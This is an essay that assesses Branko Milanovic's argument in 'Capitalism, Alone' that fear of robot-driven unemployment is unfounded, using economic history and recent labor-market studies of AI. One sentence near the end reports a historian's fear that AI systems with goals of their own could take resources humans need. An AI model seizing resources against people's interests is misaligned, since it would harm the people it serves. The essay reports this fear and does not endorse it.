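# Branko Milanovic on robots and the fear of automation in "Capitalism, Alone"

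## The book and its claim that robots are ordinary machines

Branko Milanovic is a Serbian-American economist who has spent most of his career measuring income inequality within countries and across the world. He received his doctorate from the University of Belgrade in 1987 with a dissertation on income inequality in Yugoslavia. According to his biography at the CUNY Graduate Center, he was lead economist in the World Bank's research department for almost twenty years. He became widely known in 2016 for the "elephant curve", a graph of who had gained and lost from globalization since 1988. According to *Can Capitalism Be Fixed?*, a review in The Nation, the working and middle classes of emerging countries gained a great deal, those of the rich West lost ground, and the rich did very well everywhere. Inequality is Milanovic's professional concern, which makes his advice not to fear robots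 more interesting than the same advice from a technology executive.

In *Capitalism, Alone* (2019), Milanovic argues that capitalism has become the only economic system in the world. By capitalism he means production for profit, with legally free wage labor, mostly private capital and no central coordination (p. 2). In earlier periods it always coexisted with other systems, such as slavery, serfdom, independent craftsmen and small farmers, and, for much of the twentieth century, communism. The remaining rivalry is between "liberal meritocratic" capitalism, with the United States as the main example, and state-led "political" capitalism, with China as the main example. He thinks neither is likely to dominate the whole world (p. 5). The economist Roberto Iacono, in his *Book Review* (2019), considers this classification the book's main contribution. The Nation's reviewer was less convinced,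 since only eleven countries meet Milanovic's criteria for political capitalism and he discusses only China at any length.

Milanovic turns to robots late in the book, in section 5.3 of the fifth and last chapter, "Unfounded Fear of Technological Progress" (pp. 197–205). The preceding pages deal with the spread of buying and selling into private life. People drive their own cars for profit, deliver pizza whenever it suits them and put prices on their time and even their family relations, and Milanovic thinks they do so willingly (p. 195). The move from there to robots is abrupt, and he leaves the connection unstated. If capitalism keeps turning unpaid activities into paid ones, new paid work can appear when machines take over the old jobs. One of his examples of new work, two pages into the section, is the dog-walker whom dog owners find through a phone app.

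In 5.3a (pp. 197–201), Milanovic questions the fear that automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people did before, will cause mass unemployment. He attributes much of this fear to the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any job a machine takes is lost for good. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) traces the belief to a zero-sum view of the economy, in which one person can gain only if another loses. In 5.3b (pp. 201–205), Milanovic expresses doubts about a remedy that the fear of automation has made popular, universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular, unconditional cash payment to every citizen.

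### The debate he was answering

Forecasts of job loss from automation were widespread between about 2013 and 2019. The labor economist Richard Freeman opened a 2016 article in Harvard Magazine with headlines from the time: half of all jobs gone to robots and computers within twenty years, humans out of work by 2045, a robot serving 360 hamburgers an hour. Freeman admitted that this sounded like yellow journalism. But researchers backed the predictions, and the "half our jobs" figure came from social scientists at Oxford.

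A related debate concerned ownership. The journalist David Rotman wrote three articles for MIT Technology Review, beginning in June 2013 with "How Technology Is Destroying Jobs" and ending two years later with "Who will own the robots?" Freeman had already given his answer in a 2014 article for IZA World of Labor, "Who owns the robots rules the world". He asks the reader to imagine a machine that can do your job as well as you can and bring in the same income. If you own the machine, you keep your income and get your time back, but if somebody else owns it, they collect that income and you have to look for new work at lower pay. The technology is the same in both cases, so Freeman argues that ownership decides whether it helps or hurts you. Economists track this nationally through the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital as profits, interest and rent rather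 than to workers. Freeman pointed out that labor's share had fallen in 26 of 30 OECD countries between 1990 and 2009.

Milanovic cites both men on page 198 as examples of people who speak of "owners of robots". Freeman feared that pay would stagnate or fall while a growing share of income went to whoever owned the machines. He did not predict mass unemployment, though someone who read only that page would probably think he did. In Harvard Magazine he reviewed earlier alarms about automation and found that each had proved groundless. Franklin Roosevelt complained in 1940 that the country was not finding jobs faster than invention could take them away, and then the war turned a surplus of labor into a shortage. The Kennedy administration studied the effect of automation on jobs in the early 1960s, shortly before a boom ended the scare. In the mid-1990s some analysts proclaimed the end of work,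 and the dot-com boom then raised the proportion of adults with jobs to a record. Freeman and Milanovic more or less agree on whether robots will abolish work.

### From blog post to book

The core of section 5.3a is a blog post. Evonomics reprinted it as *Three Fallacies That Make You Fear a Robot Economy*, dated 12 September 2016, and Social Europe ran it two weeks later as *Robotics Or Fascination With Anthropomorphism?* (2016). The previous autumn, in *How Technology Can Eradicate Unemployment And Jobs At The Same Time* (2015), Milanovic had noted that people were telling two seemingly contradictory stories about the future of work, that robots will end up with most of the jobs and that people will work longer and longer hours, leaving less time for leisure.

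Milanovic reused much of the wording in the book with light editing. The most important addition is a new opening paragraph on two hundred years of experience with machines that replace human labor. Whenever large-scale automation arrived or seemed about to, he writes, people feared massive unemployment and social dislocation and believed the danger was unprecedented, but the fears turned out to be exaggerated once the shock had passed (p. 197). He names no episodes there, though he could have used Freeman's list. He also added published estimates of the share of jobs at risk, a remark by the early French economist Jean-Baptiste Say about what machines would never be able to do, and the pages on UBI.

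The book also differs from the post in smaller ways. In the post, Milanovic conceded that income might shift further toward capital but said no more about it. In the book, he speaks of a rising capital share and refers the reader to his second chapter for its effect on inequality between people. The post also has a passage about raw materials, which he introduced as "not directly related to the issue of robotics". The book keeps the passage without relating it any more closely to robotics, but omits the disclaimer.

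David Gordon reviewed the book for the free-market Mises Institute in *The Left Gets Capitalism Wrong. Yet Again* (2020). He concluded that one would not miss much by tossing it aside, but he called its criticism of robot fears excellent.

### Are robots ordinary machines?

Milanovic argues that machines have been replacing labor on a significant scale since the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. Most of that labor was repetitive, though he adds that some was creative. Robots also replace labor, so he concludes that "Robots are no different from any other machine" (p. 197). If he is right, two centuries of experience with machines are a fair guide to what robots will do.

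Milanovic thinks many people treat robots as a special case because of anthropomorphism. Robots look like us, and we are fascinated by things that look like us. As evidence he cites the talk of "owners of robots," in which he detects a picture of slaveholders with a captive workforce. He says there are no owners of robots, only companies that invest in new technology and will reap the benefits (p. 198). The capital share may well rise as a result, but that could happen with any machine that replaces labor.

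This has some merit as a description of how people react to robots. Signorelli (2026), in *We are making robots more and more human. But why?*, traces the habit of picturing robots as metal people back to Fritz Lang's 1920s film *Metropolis*. He finds that robotics is still obsessed with the human form, even though the most useful robots are often just boxes on wheels. A blogger likewise observed in Residua's *Who Will Own the Robots?* (2015) that the more robots look like humans, the more dangerous they appear.

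This description fits the economists in the debate poorly, however. Freeman's IZA article defines a robot as any machinery, from computers to artificial intelligence programs, that provides a good substitute for work humans currently do. His examples are Google, which reduces the need for reference librarians, and online courses, which reduce the need for professors. Two years later he wrote that employers do not care whether a robot can think and talk like a human, only whether it can do the job more cheaply. His argument does not depend on robots having faces or metal bodies. This broad use of the word was common at the time. According to *Our Work Here Is Done*, a report on visions of a robot economy, "robots" had come to mean all such technology, including software that analyzes medical x-rays or translates English into Chinese.

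The denial that robots have owners is weaker still, because the companies that own robots have owners themselves. A reader of the blog EconoSpeak (2016), commenting under a hostile reply to the post, gave up at this sentence, unable to see the difference between owners of robots and companies owning robots. Perhaps Milanovic means that the gains from robots will reach people as ordinary profits, through ordinary shares, so economists need no new theory to follow them. That seems correct, but Freeman would agree. The remedies he proposes are employee shareholding, stock options and profit-sharing. His imagery also differs from the imagery Milanovic objects to, since the serfs in Freeman's feudal future are the humans who own no capital. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel raise the question of ownership again in "Capital in the 22nd Century", an essay about AI that can fully replace human labor.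 They argue that without a progressive tax on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are richest when that replacement happens, or to their heirs.

Milanovic's main claim is that a robot is just another machine. This is true in the sense that a robot is capital equipment that does work a person would otherwise do. But his argument requires the stronger claim that robots will affect employment as earlier machines did. That does not follow from their being machines, because machines differ enormously in how much human work they can do. A power loom could only weave, which left many other things for people to do. Freeman's first "law of robo-nomics" in Harvard Magazine is that artificial intelligence and robotics will produce machines that are better and better substitutes for humans (economists call this a rising elasticity of substitution). Somebody can grant that this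 is a difference of degree and still think that the degree matters a lot. Milanovic's aside about creative labor seems to be an attempt to answer this point, since it implies that machines have competed with more than physical and routine work before. Unfortunately, he gives no examples of creative work, where they would be most useful.

### Where the fear comes from

At the end of 5.3a, on page 201, Milanovic attributes the fear of robots to two human frailties: our ignorance of the future and our enjoyment of being frightened. Nobody knows what future technology will be like, so nobody can say what jobs it will create, what people will want or how they will use raw materials. The prospect of metal robots on the factory floor is also both scary and alluring, and it meets the same need as a scary movie. He adds that expecting the worst may also make us feel virtuous, because it shows that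 we are not naïve.

Milanovic borrows a phrase from John Maynard Keynes to describe this taste, our "readiness to be alarmed and excited". Keynes was writing about the Victorian economist Stanley Jevons and his alarm over the exhaustion of resources, not about machines (p. 256, n. 28). But Keynes also said that many other people share the trait, so the borrowing is fair enough.

Milanovic concludes from history that robotic workers are "not something we should rationally fear". Only the appeal to history supports this conclusion. Explaining why people fear something does not show that the fear is false, since even people who enjoy being frightened can be right about a danger. Our inability to predict what the new jobs will be also means that we cannot say there will be enough of them. Milanovic himself writes on page 198 that we do not know how many jobs will be lost or created.

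The thrill seems to explain the fear of people who read the headlines better than the fear of people whose jobs the headlines are about. Freeman's 2016 article mentions 4.1 million motor-vehicle operators in the United States whose work self-driving vehicles threatened, and probably few of them enjoyed worrying about it. Milanovic accepts that some workers will lose their jobs or part of their wages, and he calls these losses tragic for the individuals, which is slightly at odds with the comparison with the cinema.

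The fear of automation has since spread from robots to software. The Economist reported in *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that seven in ten Americans expect AI to make finding work harder, and that nearly a third worry about their own jobs. They are mostly alarmed by generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code, images or actions on request. These systems have no body, but Milanovic could reply that a program that holds a conversation is more human-like than any factory robot. He might be right, though the resemblance would not be evidence about jobs. The same article reports that employment in rich countries is near its all-time high, which is some evidence for his view so far.

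Milanovic therefore has to argue against the fear of automation by rejecting three ideas he calls "lump" fallacies: that the number of jobs is fixed, that human needs are limited, and that the earth holds a set quantity of usable raw materials and energy.

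## Whether the number of jobs is fixed

The first of these is the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that the number of jobs is fixed. Milanovic thinks this belief is roughly right in the short run (p. 198), because at any given moment there are only so many jobs, and if machines do more of them, people will do fewer. Over longer periods the number changes. He points to two centuries of experience in which new technologies ended up creating enough new jobs, "and actually more and better jobs ...".

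This is more careful than the version that Social Europe published in 2016. There Milanovic called it a fallacy to predict that machines will leave people jobless forever, which assumes that the prediction is wrong. In the book he names the premise behind the prediction, that the number of jobs is fixed, and a reader can at least check that premise. In an endnote, he borrows a joke from the essayist Nassim Taleb to explain why nobody can foresee the new jobs. A Stone Age planner who could predict the wheel, the joke goes, would already know how to build one (p. 256, n. 25).

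Milanovic was less careful about the losers in the book than in the earlier post. He first wrote that their losses "do not change the entire society", but in the book he wrote that the losses "do not affect society as a whole" (p. 198). The second claim is much harder to defend, because losses can affect a society that stays recognizably the same.

### How a machine can save labor without destroying jobs

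Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units, and a machine then doubles output per worker. If the industry still sells 1,000 units, it needs only 50 workers. But the goods are now cheaper to make, and if a lower price raises sales to 2,000, all 100 workers keep their jobs. If sales reach only 1,500, the industry needs 75 workers, and 25 must find work elsewhere.

Lower prices might create work elsewhere. Suppose each unit used to sell for $10, so customers spent $10,000, and wages were the only cost, so each worker earned $100. With the machine, which is assumed to cost nothing, a unit takes $5 of labor. If the price falls to $5, customers buy 1,500 units for $7,500 and have $2,500 left over, exactly enough to pay the 25 displaced workers their old wage for doing something else. This is the serious argument behind the accusation of fallacy, and it doesn't depend on a general faith in progress.

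This depends on several conditions. If the owner keeps charging $10, the saving becomes profit, and the displaced workers need the owner to spend it in a way that employs them. They also have to be able to do the work that customers now want. And customers have to spend their $2,500 on something that people make, a condition that is easy to overlook because it nearly always held for two hundred years.

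The British economist D. F. Schloss gave the fallacy its name in 1891. He was puzzled by a man who had begun making washers with a machine and felt guilty because he thought he was taking work from somebody else. Schloss blamed a theory that there is "a certain fixed amount of work to be done" (quoted in Sandwichman, 2017, *If There Is Any Such Thing*). The washer-maker was in effect assuming that sales would stay at 1,000.

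### The estimates of jobs at risk

In the book, Milanovic adds World Bank figures that were not in the post. These estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation range from 7 to 47 percent for the United States and from 6 to 55 percent for Japan. When researchers look instead at tasks, the separate activities that make up a job, the estimates for OECD countries fall to between 6 and 12 percent (pp. 198–199).

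A range from 7 to 47 percent is little better than no estimate. The top figure comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, the Oxford researchers behind the "half our jobs" headlines. *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries* (Lippolis 2019) describes their method. Frey and Osborne asked experts at an engineering workshop whether it was technically feasible to automate various occupations, which gave them labels for 70. They then scored those occupations on how much each demands perception and manipulation, creativity and social intelligence, and trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict the labels from the scores. They applied the algorithm to all 702 occupations in their data.

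Milanovic slightly misstates the rule behind the high estimates when he writes that they count occupations which more than 70 percent of "experts" expect automation to affect. According to his endnote, they count occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 0.7 (p. 256, n. 26). A model produces that probability, and an occupation can pass the threshold without 70 percent of the experts agreeing about it. Lippolis complains that Frey and Osborne say very little about who the experts were or how much they disagreed. If the experts were biased, the algorithm would have spread that bias to every occupation it scored.

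The task-based figures are lower because they allow for differences between people with the same job title. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the week with clients. A study of occupations counts both as at risk or neither, while a study of tasks can count only the first.

Neither method counts new jobs, and Milanovic rightly adds that neither could. If anything, he gives the figures too much credit when he calls them estimates of job losses. Frey and Osborne asked only what would be technically feasible within a decade or two, not whether employers would find it worth paying for, so 47 percent was not a forecast of how many people would lose their jobs, let alone stay unemployed. But the low figures are less reassuring than he suggests, since they also reflect the technology of the 2010s. Frey and Osborne listed creative and social intelligence among the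 obstacles to automation, and these obstacles look weaker now that software writes essays and holds conversations.

### Does anybody believe in the lump?

Tom Walker, under the pen name Sandwichman, wrote the hostile reply to Milanovic on EconoSpeak, *Branko's Lumps* (2016). He mainly objects that the people whom economists accuse of the fallacy do not believe it. *I don't have to show you any stinking badges* (2016) presents his evidence, a collection of more than 500 passages alleging the fallacy, from books and journals published between 1890 and 2010. None of the passages quotes a believer stating the idea. Six name a supposed believer, but Walker judges each attribution to be an uncharitable inference. He also cites an official New York report from 1890, in which more than 600 union locals explained whether and why they supported the eight-hour day. None of the locals argued that there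 was only a certain quantity of work. Walker's own example of a plain statement of the idea comes from a tract defending the English workhouse.

Walker has a stake in this because he favors shorter working hours. He explains in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* that mainstream economists commonly use the phrase to dismiss proposals to spread work by redistributing hours. Still, he has looked for believers, which seems to be more than most people who use the phrase have done. Schloss's washer-maker comes closest, but he could have worried about his workmates without having a theory of the whole economy.

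The best defense of Milanovic is that an argument can rest on an unstated assumption. Someone who reads that machines could do 47 percent of jobs, and concludes that 47 percent of workers will have nothing to do, has assumed that no new jobs will appear. The charge of fallacy therefore holds, but only against people who reason this way. Freeman's worries about pay and ownership do not assume a fixed number of jobs.

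Walker's other objection concerns the long run and comes from lectures the economist James Bonar gave in 1910. Economists had consoled hand-loom weavers who lost their work to the factories by telling them that machinery eventually employs more labor than it displaces. Bonar accepted that machines lead to more production at less cost. But he denied that any economic tendency by itself ensures a good distribution of the product, and he saw "no saving virtue" in the long run. A weaver who expected no new job within his working life could have been right, even if machinery eventually created more jobs than it destroyed.

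Milanovic accepts that the weaver's loss was a tragedy for him, so the disagreement is about whether such losses affect only the individuals. Like Milanovic, Anton Korinek, an economist who works on AI, thinks technological progress produces net gains for society. But he argues that for about four decades it has increasingly left workers behind, and he points out that the share of American men of prime working age in the labor force has fallen from 98 to 89 percent since the Second World War. Technology is surely not the only cause, but if it explains a fair part of a decline that large, Milanovic is wrong that such losses "do not affect society as a whole."

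### Enough work, and work for whom

Even if the number of jobs can change, it may not rise enough to make up for the jobs lost to automation. Milanovic has to rely on history for evidence that it will, and there is some. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) finds that occupations with many new job titles, such as "management analyst" in 1980 and "radiology technician" in 1990, grew faster than others. It associates about 60 percent of the roughly 50 million American jobs added between 1980 and 2015 with that extra growth. In the paper's model, automation moves existing tasks to machines while the invention of new tasks creates work for people, and employment depends on which happens faster. The research that best supports Milanovic's optimism therefore makes it conditional on new tasks keeping up with automation, as they have so far.

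A harder objection is that machines might do the new tasks too. In the worked example, the 25 displaced workers find jobs because customers spend their $2,500 on something else that needs human labor. If a machine can make that too, the amount of work in the economy still grows, as Milanovic expects, but the 25 remain unemployed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute continued employment through earlier waves of technology to the breadth of human abilities, which always let people move to work the machines could not do. A general-purpose AI could remove that advantage, so two centuries of experience with more specialized machines, such as looms and tractors, are weak evidence about how it would affect employment.

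Economists usually answer with comparative advantage. Even if machines were better than people at everything, the number of machines would be limited at any time, so it would pay to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave the rest of the work to people. This is a decent argument that some work would remain, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage, and if machines became cheap enough, the wage could be miserable. The argument therefore doesn't support Milanovic's promise of better jobs as well as more of them.

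In an October 2015 post for Social Europe, Milanovic had imagined a future with plenty of work and hardly any good jobs. He wrote that technology could allow a job to be split into tiny segments, each done by a different temporary worker. One person might spend a third of the day working as a sales agent, a third tending bar and a third driving a cab, undercutting professional drivers. He concluded, "No one would be unemployed and no one would hold a job."

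The same post warns readers against the lump of labor fallacy, so Milanovic evidently saw no conflict with his prediction. Strictly there is none, because the amount of work does grow. But his example of an entirely new job is writing text messages for customers who want to seem to have a girlfriend, which is not obviously better than the job it replaces. When people asked whether Detroit autoworkers could become surrogate mothers, another of his new occupations, he answered that they could not, and that this always happens while an occupation is dying out. An unemployment rate would not capture most of what is wrong with this future. The book drops the prediction, although the app-based dog-walker on page 199 would fit it.

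### What has happened since ChatGPT

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known forecasts of mass job loss. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports his prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. This forecast does not rest on the lump of labor fallacy, because unemployment can reach 20 percent if jobs disappear faster than people find new ones. Five years is also well within the period in which Milanovic agrees that the number of jobs is limited.

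The most recent American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use payroll records from ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms they can follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compare employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of economy-wide job loss.

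Workers aged 22 to 25 have done much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, so employment in the exposed groups is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them. Base pay has barely changed.

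A defender of Milanovic could point out that young people have largely found other work. Growth in the less exposed occupations offset most of the loss in the more exposed ones, and total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people still fared worse.

It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI. In the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The figure drops to 9 points once the researchers control for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, and to 8 points, no longer statistically significant, when they also control for interest rates and remote work. They note that education might be the channel through which AI has its effect, in which case controlling for it hides part of the effect.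 The exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same problem. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

Unlike the American researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard know which workers use the technology. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven exposed occupations such as software development, journalism and accounting, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after the chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was about zero, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen in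 Denmark too, but it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

This counts against the view that AI caused the American gap. But the Danish records stop in December 2024, only two years after ChatGPT's release, and the American gap has widened considerably since then. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect common to both groups. If employers everywhere hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve, the Danish method won't detect it.

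Smaller markets have changed faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study in the report found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. Studies of whole sectors can show more positive results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites one in which employment and wage bills rose on average in the more exposed sectors, with declines where AI substitutes more directly for workers.

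### Testing a claim about the long run

These results bear more directly on Amodei's forecast than on Milanovic's claim, because Amodei gave a number and a deadline that can be checked by 2030. So far the payroll data look nothing like 20 percent unemployment, although he said the trouble would start in entry-level office work. Milanovic never says how long the long run is, so no early study can refute him, which should make his readers a little uneasy. If jobs vanish this decade, he can call it the short run, and if they don't, they could still vanish in the next decade, when the machines will be more capable.

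Early data can still show whether the mechanism he relies on is operating, and the Danish survey is encouraging. About 8 percent of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote the tools reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with about 17 percent of those whose employers had promoted them. Most users (85 percent) put the time they saved into other tasks. Adopters who moved to a new occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, though there were too few of them to shift the average. People are doing these new tasks for now, but the survey cannot show whether software will take over the checking as well.

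The payroll data show lost jobs better than new ones. The main sample follows established firms, and though Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave, they admit that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses. They also classify workers by a 2010 list of occupations, so any kind of job invented since then is counted under an older heading. Milanovic could fairly object that this is a poor way to find new occupations, as radiology technician once was.

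The hiring slowdown may matter most for his remark about society as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and manuals, while it complements knowledge they pick up through practice. People get that practice in junior jobs. A firm that stops hiring 23-year-olds saves money now and relies on other firms to train its future senior staff, and if most firms do this, there will be fewer experienced people to hire in 2040. By 2026, Milanovic was writing of a "surplus population" whom AI leaves without work for years or for life, which is hard to reconcile with losses that affect only the individuals involved.

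## Unlimited needs and the historical analogies

Milanovic cannot say what the new jobs will be, but he expects them because he rejects the second "lump" fallacy, the idea that human needs are limited (pp. 199–200). He argues that people's needs depend on the technology they know. A need to fly to Pluto has no economic importance today because nobody can satisfy it. Similarly, a Roman senator may have wished to record his speech, but that wish had no economic importance until recording became possible. New technology therefore creates new wants and new jobs to serve them.

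His evidence is a list of products that people did not foresee needing. Fifteen years before he wrote, they could not imagine needing a smartphone, so they could not imagine the work that came with its apps, such as driving for Uber. Forty years before, they could not imagine wanting a computer at home. A hundred years before, they could not imagine wanting a private car, so they could not foresee Detroit, Toyota or the Michelin restaurant guide. The Michelin guide is the best example, because a forecaster who had correctly predicted the car would still not have predicted restaurant inspectors.

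The list shows that people are bad at foreseeing what they will want, but it is weaker evidence about whether people will have work. Milanovic picks products that succeeded and does not count the jobs they created or destroyed. In every case, the machines of the time could not do the new work by themselves. Unlimited needs mean unlimited demand for output, but not for human labor if machines can produce the new things too.

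In 2019, Uber was one of Milanovic's examples of new work. People still want rides, but his *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* (2026) includes taxi drivers among the workers for whom AI is a substitute, along with programmers, translators, legal assistants and teachers.

### What Ricardo and Keynes thought

Milanovic writes that even famous economists, such as David Ricardo and John Maynard Keynes, thought human needs were limited. He is wrong about Ricardo. In the chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, Ricardo quotes Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for conveniences, ornaments and furniture "seems to have no limit or certain boundary". Ricardo says he was, and still is, "deeply impressed" with its truth. He had once used it to argue that machines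 do workers no lasting harm. He reasoned that if stocking-makers lost their jobs, their employers would use the capital to make something else that people wanted.

He then changed his mind about machines, but not about needs. His new argument was that building a machine could reduce the funds available for wages. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labor. His workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which leaves him £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine, and at the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 and is no poorer than before, but he has only £5,500 left to employ people the next year. The workers he lets go still want as much as before but have no income to buy it with.

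Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". But he also expected cheaper goods to let owners save more, and those savings to employ people again, and he warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, reads him as denying that consumption is unlimited. But Liu then describes a mechanism in which owners keep the gains, which concerns income and is consistent with unlimited wants.

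The charge against Keynes may be fairer, but Milanovic supports it only with the title of one of Keynes's essays. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, quote a passage from that essay in which Keynes blames the unemployment of 1930 on "the growing-pains of over-rapid changes". He thought efficiency had risen faster than the economy could find new uses for labor, which can happen even if people's needs are unlimited.

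### Spinners and weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 machines had cut this to 300. This led to a golden age for handloom weavers, rather than the disaster for labor one might have expected, because yarn was suddenly cheap and weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. Many former spinners took up the loom. Anyone who formed a view of machinery in those years would have shared Milanovic's optimism, as Ricardo did at first.

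Then manufacturers mechanized weaving as well. A handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, and in real terms the wage more than halved. This happened despite strong demand for cotton goods, which made up 42 percent of British exports by value in 1814–1816. The mills employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, compared with 240,000 at handlooms, and no other industry was growing fast enough to employ the rest.

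The power loom cannot have caused the whole fall in pay. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, when pay had already been dropping for years. Overcrowding was probably part of the cause, since weaving was easy to learn and the number of handloom weavers grew by more than 50,000 between 1806 and 1820. Still, their pay never recovered. It was down to 75 pence by 1830, and there were at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

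Workers elsewhere did not do well either. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the British economy were largely flat from the end of the 1700s into the 1820s, and probably did not start rising until the 1830s. They date the spread of new tasks for workers to after about 1850. Mokyr and colleagues are more positive. They find no large-scale technological unemployment and say the end of the handloom trade mostly affected one generation, but they also cite an estimate that British wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s.

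So Milanovic is right about the number of jobs in industrial Britain. But his claim about better jobs came true mainly for the weavers' children and grandchildren, because the shock took seventy years to pass. He also leaves out a condition that Mokyr and colleagues give as a reason why the worst fears did not come true, which is that the machines of the early 19th century "could only replace a limited number of human activities". Factories therefore needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products later created work for people such as telegraph operators.

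The decades after the Second World War fit his argument better. Acemoglu and Johnson (2022), in *Power and Progress*, estimate that new tasks in the United States roughly kept up with automation between 1947 and 1987, but that automation was much faster and new tasks appeared much more slowly between 1987 and 2017. New kinds of work kept appearing in the later period, as the growth of new job titles since 1980 shows, so the process Milanovic describes has continued. But the rate at which new work appears can change a great deal within one lifetime, and the argument from unlimited needs doesn't explain why it should be high.

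### Paper and horses

The third "lump" fallacy concerns raw materials and energy. Milanovic accepts that there are geological limits, but argues that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it or invent a substitute, such as beet sugar or synthetic rubber (p. 200). Stanley Jevons expected paper to run short and hoarded so much that his children still had some left more than fifty years after his death (p. 256, n. 28).

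This is a good argument about paper, but it is awkward beside an argument about jobs, because firms also look for substitutes for labor when it becomes expensive. Ricardo wrote that "machinery and labour are in constant competition", and that employers often have no use for a machine until wages rise.

Jean-Baptiste Say's remark is more awkward still. Say claimed that no machine would ever carry people and goods through a crowded city as "even the worst horses" can (pp. 199–200). Milanovic rightly quotes this as another failure to imagine the future, but Say's mistake was to underestimate machines. Motor vehicles took over the work without creating more and better jobs for horses.

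In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, observes that technology and prosperity raised the demand for horses for thousands of years. Even railways, which replaced horses on long routes, increased demand overall, because they carried so many more passengers and so much more freight that horses gained more work on short trips than they lost on long ones. Some people had predicted that canals, railways or bicycles would make the horse obsolete, and for a long time they seemed wrong. But by about 1920, machines could do almost anything a horse could do, and economic growth no longer raised demand for horses. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1970.

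Someone who applied Milanovic's reasoning about workers to horses in 1900 would have had an excellent historical record to support it. That record was accurate, but it depended on the existence of many jobs that only horses could do.

Lowenstein is more worried about human survival than about employment. Feeding millions of horses took land that people came to want for other purposes. He fears that AI systems with goals of their own would have a similar incentive to take resources that humans need. In September 2026 Milanovic called this a "nice paper" but classed it as philosophy and did not pursue such questions, saying he does not know enough. But the history of demand for horses is economics, and it bears directly on section 5.3a of his book.

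Unlike horses, people can own property, including shares in the machines that replace them, and live on the returns. This helps only those who own enough, and it replaces their lost income without giving them work.

Unlike horses, people can also vote for measures that protect them, such as a tax on the machines that replace them. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and Acemoglu and Johnson consider the lack of political voice and of legal trade unions critical to understanding why workers gained so little from early industrialization. Modern voters could do much better, though they would probably find it easier to protect incomes than jobs.

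The remaining difference is that people often want other people to do things for them. Of the three, only this one creates demand for human labor as such. Lowenstein's partial answer is that many people are fond of horses and still keep them, but the number of horses they keep is below 25 million.

### Work that AI can already do

The horse argument matters more now that AI is no longer confined to a few narrow tasks. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of 35, who ranged from recent graduates to seasoned academics. His estimate covers the work they did then, and he treats deciding what such an office should do next as a different and more important question. Even so, economic analysis is the sort of work that people were supposed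 to keep once machines had taken over the factories. If AI can do most of it, new office occupations are not safe from automation just because they are new.

The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expects future jobs to be radically different and the transition to require a lot of adaptation.

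### The ice skater

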